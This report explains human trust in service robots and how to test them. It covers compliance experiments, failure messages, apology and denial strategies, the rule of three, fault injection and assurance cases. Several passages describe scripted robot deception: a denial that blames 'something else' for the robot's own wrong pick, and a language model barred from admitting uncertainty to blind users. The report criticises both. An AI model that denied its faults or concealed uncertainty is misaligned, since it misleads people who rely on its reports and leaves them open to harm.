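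Whether people are alone or in a group also affects how readily they do what a robot asks. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 people on their own did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. Washburn and colleagues add that when the robot carried a box of cookies, people on their own let it in as readily as groups did, and that many of those who helped recognised that it was a security risk.

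More recent work on health advice supports this. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered, and participants tended to believe the robot. They mostly assumed the person had forgotten or overlooked something. This happened whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. A robot that reminds people to take their pills should therefore help them check the facts, for example by asking them to count the pills left in the box before taking another.

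### Capable robots left unused

People can also rely on a robot too little, an error that gets less attention than relying on it too much. Washburn and colleagues describe three remotely operated combat robots that went to Iraq in 2007. In earlier acceptance tests, the robots had moved unexpectedly because of a loose wire, a broken solder joint and an overheated motor. Engineers improved the design before the robots left, but soldiers still refused to take them on patrol.

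The soldiers may have been wise to be cautious, since an unexpected movement by an armed robot could kill someone. The same caution makes less sense with a robot that carries lidded cups.

Laboratory experiments probably understate this problem. People who want to avoid robots rarely volunteer to take part, and the people who volunteer have already agreed to cooperate.

### Cute robots and robots with broad shoulders

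A robot's appearance influences people before they have any evidence of what it can do. Weerawardhana and colleagues showed 46 people videos of two robots giving instructions. One was TIAGo, which has a partly human shape, and the other was a Turtlebot, a small box on wheels. The table gives the share of people who said they would comply.

| Instruction | TIAGo | Turtlebot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow me to the fire assembly point | 93% | 79% |
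| Put your identity card on my back | 25% | 38% |
| Unplug another robot's internet cable | 66% | 88% |

TIAGo's broad shoulders reminded people of a policeman or a guide, which made them more willing to comply with it in the fire scenario. For the other two requests, more people said they would comply with the Turtlebot, and some mentioned that it looked cute or unthreatening. Participants were responding to videos, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real encounters. Still, looking cute or having broad shoulders has nothing to do with whether a robot knows the way out or will keep a driving licence safe.

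A heroic look is therefore risky on a robot that people might follow into danger, and a cute look is risky on one that asks for private information or carries hot drinks. Designers can instead use appearance to narrow what people expect the robot to do. People would be less likely to hand the cup-fetching robot a coffee pot if it had a tray with one cup-sized hollow than if it had a humanlike hand.

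### What weeks of use can teach

*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) followed six blind people who each used a suitcase-shaped guide robot in a museum in three separate weeks. When people blocked the way, the user could speak to them or press a button to have the robot ask them to move. At first the participants tried out the functions. Later they increasingly let the robot speak in noisy or crowded places and spoke themselves in quiet ones.

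Here, specificity developed through use. But the group was small and the finding is about people's preferences, so it does not establish that they relied on the robot at the right moments.

Experience can also lead people to trust a robot more than they should. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment in which people's trust in a robot rose over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. Participants may have learned to work around its errors, which would justify relying on it more, or they may simply have grown used to it.

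### Before the first failure

A good demonstration can leave people with too much trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve puzzles with a TIAGo robot and warned them that it might make minor errors. After one puzzle without errors, participants rated their trust in the robot at an average of 6.66 out of 7. After its first failure, the average fell to 5.69.

One success is very weak evidence that a robot is reliable. The cup-fetching robot would bring a wine glass safely in two out of three demonstrations, and a salesperson could stop after the first if it went well. A first session at home should include errands the robot cannot do. The resident might watch it fetch a lidded cup, refuse a coffee pot and stop when someone covers its camera. She could predict what the robot will do before each test, and the installer could repeat the ones she gets wrong.

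Showing people the robot's limits is not enough. Half of the people in the staged fire had watched the robot go wrong minutes earlier but still followed it. The session should therefore also have people practice overruling the robot. The resident could press the stop button during a delivery, turn down a suggestion and get her own drink while the robot waits.

*The trustworthy and acceptable HRI checklist (TA-HRI)* (Kraus, Babel and colleagues, 2022) recommends training, manuals and tutorials to keep people from giving a robot tasks it was not designed for. These materials should state the robot's reliability for each task in numbers, such as "98 of 100 lidded cups arrive safely, but only 67 of 100 wine glasses." A single figure of 85% would hide the difference that the resident most needs to know. The figures must come from homes like hers, and the manufacturer must revise them after any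 update that changes how the robot grips.

Such reliability figures may not persuade people. Weerawardhana and colleagues asked 50 people to rank six ways of convincing them to follow a robot in a fire. Twelve gave first place to simply repeating the instruction, and only eight to a statistic. But a reliability figure is meant to help people decide whether to rely on the robot, so it is useful if it leads the resident to fetch the wine glass herself.

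Warnings can also make failures easier to accept. *Expect the Unexpected* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2021) cites evidence that people judge a robot and its service more favourably after a failure if they knew beforehand that the robot was imperfect.

### What the robot should say when something goes wrong

When a robot gives no message, people make up their own explanations for what it does. When a wheeled robot collecting cups in a house paused because it had trouble calculating a route, some of the people it was serving thought it was carefully checking the room, and others thought it was confused. If it was still stuck after 25 seconds, it turned on the spot. One person liked the turn, and another felt that the robot had lost control. Someone who mistakes a fault for caution may step closer at the wrong time.

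In a 2018 review, Honig and Oron-Gilad described dealing with a robot's failure as a series of steps. The robot has to communicate that something is wrong, and a person has to notice the message, understand it, and be willing and able to act. A useful message therefore describes the fault, the robot's current state and what the person needs to do.

| What happened | Message that leaves people guessing | Message they can act on |
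|---|---|---|
| Missed grasp | "Something went wrong." | "I couldn't pick up the blue mug. I've stopped and my gripper is empty. Please turn the handle towards me." |
| Scanner blocked | "Sensor error 14." | "I can't detect people, so I won't move. Please wipe the black strip on my front, then press the green button." |
| Water on the floor | "I'm sorry." | "I've spilled water beside the sofa. I'm staying here. Please keep off the wet floor. I've called your carer." |

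*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that robots announce changes of state with both light and speech, so that people with poor sight or hearing can follow. If retrying fails, the robot should offer to hand over to a human contact.

Tabatabaei and colleagues tested how much the robot needs to say after it fails. It failed in three of the six puzzles by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place, or carrying on without having picked one up. Afterwards, it ignored the failure, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault and apologised. When the fault it named was a misplaced or missed piece, it also corrected the mistake.

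When the robot misplaced or missed a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the failure. Trust did not differ significantly between the vague and specific messages, even though the specific one came with a repair. After the robot froze, no message made a significant difference, perhaps because the robot had already started moving again.

That does not make vague messages good enough for a home, because the participants had the puzzle in front of them and could see what was wrong without help, while a resident whose robot has failed in the kitchen cannot. The researchers also measured trust, and a message can raise trust without helping anyone fix the problem.

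When the guide robot used by Hata and colleagues stopped, software sent a camera image to a language model, which described the obstacle to the user in one sentence, such as a crowd of about three people facing away. A blind user can act on that description. But the model's instructions forbade phrases such as "I do not know", so it had to guess when the image was unclear. A user who cannot see the obstacle needs to know when the robot is unsure.

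Requests to strangers need even more care. The museum robot could say "Excuse me, please move" or "Excuse me, please help me", but visitors sometimes misunderstood. "Please move the yellow cone" would have made it clear what to do.

When a robot fails, the person best placed to help may not be its user. Honig and Oron-Gilad imagine Maggie, an 85-year-old whose robot breaks down in a shopping mall while carrying things she cannot carry herself. A security guard could put her shopping in a cart and store the robot, or her daughter could collect them both. This works only if somebody has prepared for it by making the robot roll freely for the guard and light enough for the daughter to lift into a car. People may also be unwilling to help when the failure is serious, since few will approach a robot that has just started a fire.

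### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Researchers have mostly studied four things a robot can say to win back trust. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof* gives the wording used in an experiment in which 164 people worked in a virtual warehouse with a robot that loaded boxes and sometimes picked the wrong one.

| Strategy | What the robot said |
|---|---|
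| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" |

The results of such experiments conflict. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) reviewed earlier work on apologies and found three studies in which they repaired trust and three in which they did not. Esterwood and Robert later did a meta-analysis of 22 repair studies, and *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that regaining trust was difficult and that apologies did not always help. But in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), justifications, promises and even denials all repaired trust.

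Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the kind of failure. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error restored people's belief in their partner's ability, good will and integrity, while explaining a deliberate choice restored only their belief in its ability. A resident may forgive a robot that dropped her cup more easily than one that decided to serve someone else first.

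A robot's promises can increase or reduce people's trust in it. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a promise restored more trust than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

Every strategy for repairing trust becomes less effective as a robot's failures repeat. Esterwood and Robert had a robot make three mistakes and try to repair trust after each. By the end, none of the four strategies worked, according to Safety+Health's *‘Three strikes’*. Robert concluded that trust may not be able to recover fully after three violations.

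Three is unlikely to be a universal limit. In the puzzle experiment, trust was about as high after the third failure as after the first, though the failures were harmless and the robot completed a puzzle without a mistake between failures. Tabatabaei and colleagues also compared people who saw the same failure three times with people who saw three different ones. The people who saw different failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second failure but not after the third, and trust did not differ significantly between the groups at either point. Only 18 people saw the same failure throughout, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

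### When repairing trust is manipulation

These experiments generally count a repair as successful if trust recovers. But the researchers script the robot's mistakes, and an apology does not make the robot more reliable. If a manufacturer picked whichever message restored the most trust, it might pick the most misleading one. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes denials as probably working through misinformation.

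The objection is sound when trust has fallen to the right level. Suppose the robot breaks a wine glass, and the resident lowers her estimate of how often it handles wine glasses successfully from 85% to 65%. The true rate is 67%, so her estimate is now more accurate. An apology that raises it back to 80% makes her feel better but also makes her more likely to be nearby when the robot breaks another glass. Likewise, people who stop trusting a robot after three mistakes in a short session may have judged it correctly.

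It is weaker when people overreact. If the robot drops one lidded cup and the resident then expects it to succeed only 70% of the time, a true explanation that brings her back to 95% moves her closer to the actual rate of 98%. An explanation can also make her trust more specific. If the robot explains that it dropped a glass because the glass was wet, she has reason to dry glasses first but not to stop asking for lidded cups.

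A robot's admission of a fault may also be evidence that it is a better robot, because one that detects its failures is safer to use than one that carries on. But the admission is evidence of this only if a monitor detected the fault. In the puzzle experiment, the researchers had programmed both the failures and the admissions, so the admissions did not show that the robot could detect its failures.

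In an online experiment, *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found compensation to be the most effective repair. Bringing a fresh drink after a spill solves the resident's immediate problem, so the robot should do it where that is safe. But if the robot still spills as often as before, the replacement drink should not lead her to expect fewer spills.

A manufacturer can test each message by comparing people's expectations with the robot's measured success rate before and after they hear it. It should drop any message that widens the gap, however much people like it. A robot should promise to do better only if something has changed, for example if it has a new grip that has passed its trials. In *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, Esterwood advises that a robot should master a new task before it tries to repair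 anyone's trust. The cup-fetching robot should stop offering to fetch wine glasses until it can carry them.

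## Testing whether a robot meets the requirements

A resident who knows that 98 of 100 lidded cups arrive safely can decide what to ask the robot for. A care home deciding whether to accept the robot also needs to know what happened to the other two cups. Leaving one in the wrong room is a nuisance, but dropping one on a resident's foot might be a reason to reject the robot. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that gets 99% of 10,000 daily movements right still makes 100 mistakes a day. The care home would need to know how serious those mistakes are too, because they could all be crooked napkins or could include a broken wrist.

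A success rate also counts some dangerous runs as successes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore sorts trials into four outcomes, shown here with examples for the cup-fetching robot.

| | No unacceptable violation | Unacceptable violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Safe success: the cup arrives | Unsafe success: the cup arrives after the arm has swung past a visitor's face |
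| Task not completed | Safe failure: the robot puts the cup down and calls for help | Unsafe failure: the robot drops the cup on someone |

A clean record in ordinary conditions is weak evidence of safety, because a robot can often complete tasks unsafely when something goes wrong. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned models on six simulated tasks for robot arms. Neither model broke a safety rule in 600 ordinary runs, or in another 600 that varied the scene at random using the simulator's standard settings. The researchers then introduced deliberate faults, such as delayed commands. In 281 of the 1,661 valid runs with faults (17%), the model completed the task but broke a safety rule on the way.

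### What a run of successes can show

Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record is

$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$

The statistical *rule of three* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates the exact bounds for 20 and 50 trials.

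| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.7, so a tester who plans for one failure needs about 4,700 trials to support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. The tester has to fix the number of trials beforehand, because continuing until the result looks good invalidates the bound. Sequential tests are designed to allow early stopping, and *Physical AI* cites one that compares robots with up to 32% fewer trials.

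Trials are often less independent than they look. If a robot fetches each of 30 cups ten times without a failure, the tester has 300 successes from only 30 cups. For a claim about cups the robot has never handled, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) advises counting objects rather than trials, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 10% instead of 1%. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns of a similar problem with long runs, in which each job depends on the state left by earlier jobs.

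### Why operating hours cannot prove that a stop function works

Performance level d, which the safety controller on an earlier version of Agility's Digit robot met, requires a safety function to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, showing this from operating experience would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one robot running continuously. Agility's robots had logged about 65,000 hours by November, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

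Even if no safety function failed in that time, the upper bound would be 46 dangerous failures per million hours. On the scale in Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, that supports only level a, the lowest of five. The earlier Digits also worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence that the robot would stop for someone beside it. A broken stop function can go unnoticed until somebody needs it, so operating hours are evidence of its reliability only if something checks it regularly.

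Operating hours are much better at ruling out gross faults. Suppose an engineering analysis leaves an assessor 80% sure that the stop function fails dangerously once in a million hours, with a 20% chance that a hidden flaw makes it fail once in 10,000 hours. After 65,000 hours of regular checks without a failure, Bayes' rule gives more than 99.9% confidence in the lower failure rate. But if the suspected flaw would cause a failure only once in 100,000 hours, confidence rises to just 88%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) similarly concludes that combining road tests of driverless cars with other evidence helps, but that for extremely low failure rates the other evidence must already be very strong.

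Engineers therefore calculate a performance level from the design. According to Keyence's *PL Parameters*, the calculation uses the circuit's structure, how long its components last before failing dangerously, the share of those failures that self-tests detect, and the risk that a single cause will make several components fail. Suppose the parts of a stop circuit fail dangerously once in 200,000 hours, and self-tests catch 90% of those failures in time to stop the robot. The undetected failures then occur once in 2 million hours, which is within the range for level d. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) offers more precise models for circuits with one or two channels.

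This works for relays and processors with known failure rates, but nobody can look up the failure rate of a neural network that detects people. That is another reason to keep the stop function on simple, separate hardware. The network still needs trials, including many in which something goes wrong.

### A test plan for the cup-fetching robot

The buyer should agree on the pass thresholds before testing begins. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a system for testing robot arms in simulation, requires a robot's control software to meet five thresholds at once, including a grasp success rate of at least 92%, a drop rate of at most 3% and no collisions. The collision threshold should also specify a number of trials, because a robot with no collisions in 50 runs may still have a collision rate of nearly 6%.

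Testing starts with ordinary errands. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs for each condition, and repeats a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. Simulation can replace up to a quarter of the real runs if its results closely track reality, and none otherwise.

The tester then introduces faults.

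| Fault | How the tester causes it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A screen hides a moving dummy until it is 1.2 metres away | The robot stops before contact |
| Delay | Software holds back every distance reading by 0.6 seconds | The base stops, although readings keep arriving |
| Conflicting inputs | The scanner places the dummy at 0.8 metres, the camera at 2.4 | The robot drives no faster than 0.65 metres per second |
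| Lost communication | Someone switches off the Wi-Fi during an errand | The robot finishes the errand and accepts no new spoken requests |
| False success | The gripper reports that it is holding a cup when it is empty | The robot notices before it leaves the kitchen |

Most fault tests need no special hardware. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes rerouting a robot's sensor messages through a small program that corrupts, delays or drops them. *BT-Agent* (2026) includes faults in which a step reports success without finishing, such as when a robot reports that it has arrived but has the wrong view. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 types of fault for simulation, including loose joints, a weakening grip and a fading battery. Many of these faults develop gradually, so a tester who only disconnects cables will miss them.

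Nguyen and colleagues also measure the impact of a failure as the probability that it harms someone or something, multiplied by the severity of the harm. Spilling hot coffee has more impact than spilling iced water, even when both are equally likely. The tester can use this measure to decide which faults to test most often, and should use dummies and cold water when testing the worst ones.

The tester has to check that each intended fault happened. *Alpha* (2026) tried to delay a simulated robot's view by about 0.6, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. But the simulator had not stored enough past images, so the error in the object's position was exactly 2.5 centimetres at every setting. Someone who looked only at the settings would have concluded that the robot coped as well with a long delay as with a short one.

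A fault can also take effect without testing anything, for example when commands to an arm arrive late while the arm is waiting anyway. In one of Tian and colleagues' experiments, all 1,600 faults took effect, but only 77% of the runs exposed the robot to the intended danger. One type of fault, which made a robot release an object before the receiver was ready, led to a safety violation in all 200 runs. The tester should therefore try many handovers with people who take the cup slowly or let go again.

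### Triggering every fallback

*Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from the German statutory accident insurers' association (DGUV), explains that the specification for each safety function must name the event that triggers it, the reaction it must produce and the performance level it needs. A tester can work through these specifications and trigger every function.

Timing matters too, because the humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. The cup-fetching robot has six triggers for its degraded modes, and each could occur while the robot is crossing the room, standing in a doorway, handing over the cup or pressing against someone, which makes 24 combinations. If the tester sets off the trigger at a random moment in each of 59 runs of one combination, and every stop meets the time limit, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such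 stops would exceed it. Doing this for every combination takes 1,416 runs, or about 118 hours at five minutes each. Simulation could cover many of these runs, but not those in which the contact force or the real braking time determines the result.

The tester also has to record what state the robot ends up in. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists an EU requirement that a machine under wireless control must stop automatically when it loses the signal. A robot can pass a test of that requirement and still hurt someone by falling. Agility Robotics found that an earlier version of Digit fell over when it lost contact with its safety controller.

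### Newcomers and old hands

Engineers who have worked beside a robot for months step around it without thinking, so they are poor judges of whether a visitor could predict what it will do. The tester needs people who have never seen the robot, including some with walking frames or poor sight. For example, the robot could reach for one of several cups and pause halfway while the newcomer says which one it is reaching for. Each person can be a newcomer only once, so the tester must plan what each one will see.

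Other problems appear only after weeks of use. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that the novelty of a robot wears off over several weeks, and that people may grow more confident while the hardware wears out. They think the most important case is the person who trusts the robot too much after many routine handovers, which a single session cannot reveal. A tester could ask ten residents to agree to occasional staged faults over two months, then have the robot deliver cold water with a loose lid in the first week and again in the eighth. If seven residents check the lid the first time and only two the second, they have come to rely on the robot more than its ability justifies.

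### Measures for each requirement

Pagliarani and colleagues propose measures for all three dimensions of trustworthiness. The results in the last column are invented for the cup-fetching robot.

| Requirement | Measure | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Smallest safety margin during a run | 0.25 for contact force |
| Safety | How often the real margin is smaller than the robot's cautious estimate | 8% of runs, against a permitted 5% |
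| Safety | Time to get back within limits, with unrecovered runs listed separately | Up to 1.2 seconds in 57 runs, never in 2 |
| Behavioural intelligibility | How well people anticipate the movement, and how soon they identify its goal | 70% name the right cup by halfway |
| Perceptual alignment | What users expect minus what the robot can do | +18 points for wine glasses, −13 for lidded cups |
| Perceptual alignment | How often people overrule the robot, avoid it needlessly or pull away | 3 of 20 pull their hand back |

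For contact force, the margin is

$\rho_F = 1 - \dfrac{F}{F_{\max}}$

where $F$ is the measured force and $F_{\max}$ is the limit for that person and situation. A force of 60 newtons against a limit of 80 gives a margin of 0.25, and a force of 100 newtons gives −0.25, which is a violation.

Pagliarani and colleagues advise against combining these measures into one trustworthiness score. A robot that scored 95 for intelligibility, 95 for alignment and 50 for safety would average 80 and rank above a robot that scored 78 on all three. Averaging within a single measure can also mislead. The resident who expects 85% success with every kind of drink has an average error of zero, even though she overestimates the robot's success with wine glasses by 18 percentage points.

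Testers also need to measure behaviour alongside questionnaires about trust, because people may obey a robot they rate as less trustworthy, as the visitors in Salem's study did. Collecting both in the same session lets the tester notice when the two conflict and ask why.

### The assurance case

An *assurance case* sets out why someone should believe a claim about a system. It consists of the claim, the evidence, an argument connecting them, and *defeaters*, which are reasons the claim might not hold. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked example about an AI coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The example's main claim is that the agent and any updates to it have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, which is much easier to check than a claim that the agent is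 safe.

The claim for the cup-fetching robot might be that fewer than one errand in a million will injure someone in a collision over the next six months, in 50 homes within the operating envelope and with the present software. Showing this directly would take 3 million errands without an injury, or about eight years with 50 robots. The argument therefore divides a collision injury into three events that must all happen.

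| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steps into the robot's path on at most 1 errand in 20 | Logs from a pilot in similar homes | A toddler who follows the robot everywhere |
| The robot then fails to stop at most 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 trials with moving dummies and no failures | People who look or move unlike the dummies |
| The collision then exceeds the injury limit at most 1 time in 100 | 300 measured impacts, all below the limit | Padding that hardens with age |

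Multiplying the three rates gives one injury in 2 million errands. This method takes 3,300 trials and a pilot instead of 3 million errands, but it is valid only if the events are independent. A wet floor could make the robot fail to stop and also make it hit harder. In the worst case, every failure to stop would cause an injury, or one injury in 20,000 errands. The tester should therefore repeat the impact measurements in the conditions that made stopping difficult.

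*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three types of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as several injuries in the first month. An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as a force sensor being out of calibration. An *undercutting* defeater shows that the evidence, even if sound, gives little support to the claim. For example, if the robot detects body heat and the test dummies were warmer than people, 3,000 genuine successes would reveal little about how it stops for people.

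Manufacturers have an incentive to quickly dismiss defeaters, which are reasons a safety claim might be wrong. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording why each one was included or dismissed, the assumptions behind that judgement and the potential impact. A care home could then read why the manufacturer dismissed a defeater about toddlers, and object if its residents' young grandchildren visit every Sunday.

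### After a software update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the software version that the claim covers. Repeating every test after every update would be impractical, so the manufacturer has to work out which claims each change affects.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New voice for spoken messages | Whether people understand the messages |
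| New grasping model | Grasps, spills, handovers, and how well people anticipate the arm |
| New network for detecting people | All 3,000 stopping trials, and every fallback that depends on detecting someone |
| Heavier arm | Stopping distances, impact forces and stability |

Separate safety hardware also reduces retesting. If a new grasping model cannot change the speed limits or the stop function, most of the earlier evidence about how the robot stops remains valid.

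A better average does not by itself justify releasing an update, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also argues. An update might halve the number of missed grasps but cause a new kind of spill. Small increases in failures are also hard to detect. If an update doubled the failure rate from 2% to 4%, the tester would need about 1,100 errands with each version to have an 80% chance of noticing. A pilot in 30 homes could complete the errands for the new version in two days, before the update reached everyone else.

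Passing a failed test on one retry is not enough to show that a repair worked, because a robot could pass by luck. *LEAF* (2026) had AI models control robots and reran tasks they had failed, under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 got the same result in 90% of 60 pairs of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in 72% of 72 pairs.

The manufacturer should also test an update on people who know the old version. A resident who has learned that the robot always passes behind the sofa may step into its path when it starts going round the front.

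### Who should do the testing

The manufacturer has to do much of the fault testing itself, because it has access to the software and can fix the faults it finds. But its engineers know which situations the robot handles well. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, independent evaluation is most important when developers choose the scenarios or decide what counts as a violation. An outside tester should therefore keep some scenarios secret until the day of the test.

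Buyers should ask how independent the tester is. NVIDIA announced that Agility will use NVIDIA's inspection lab to check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before an outside body carries out the final certification. NVIDIA also supplies the computer and some of the software for the system that detects people near Digit. The lab's knowledge of those parts may help it find faults, but NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result, so the outside body's certification matters more.

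A certificate also cannot cover a particular building. The care home should run its own trial with its floors, doors, residents and night staff, and should be free to return the robot if the robot fails. The home should be careful about changing the robot to make it pass. Lundteigen explains that, under the EU directive that applies until January, a company that modifies what a machine does may legally become its builder. If the home fitted a larger gripper so that the robot could carry coffee pots, the home might have to assess the risks and prove the robot's safety itself.
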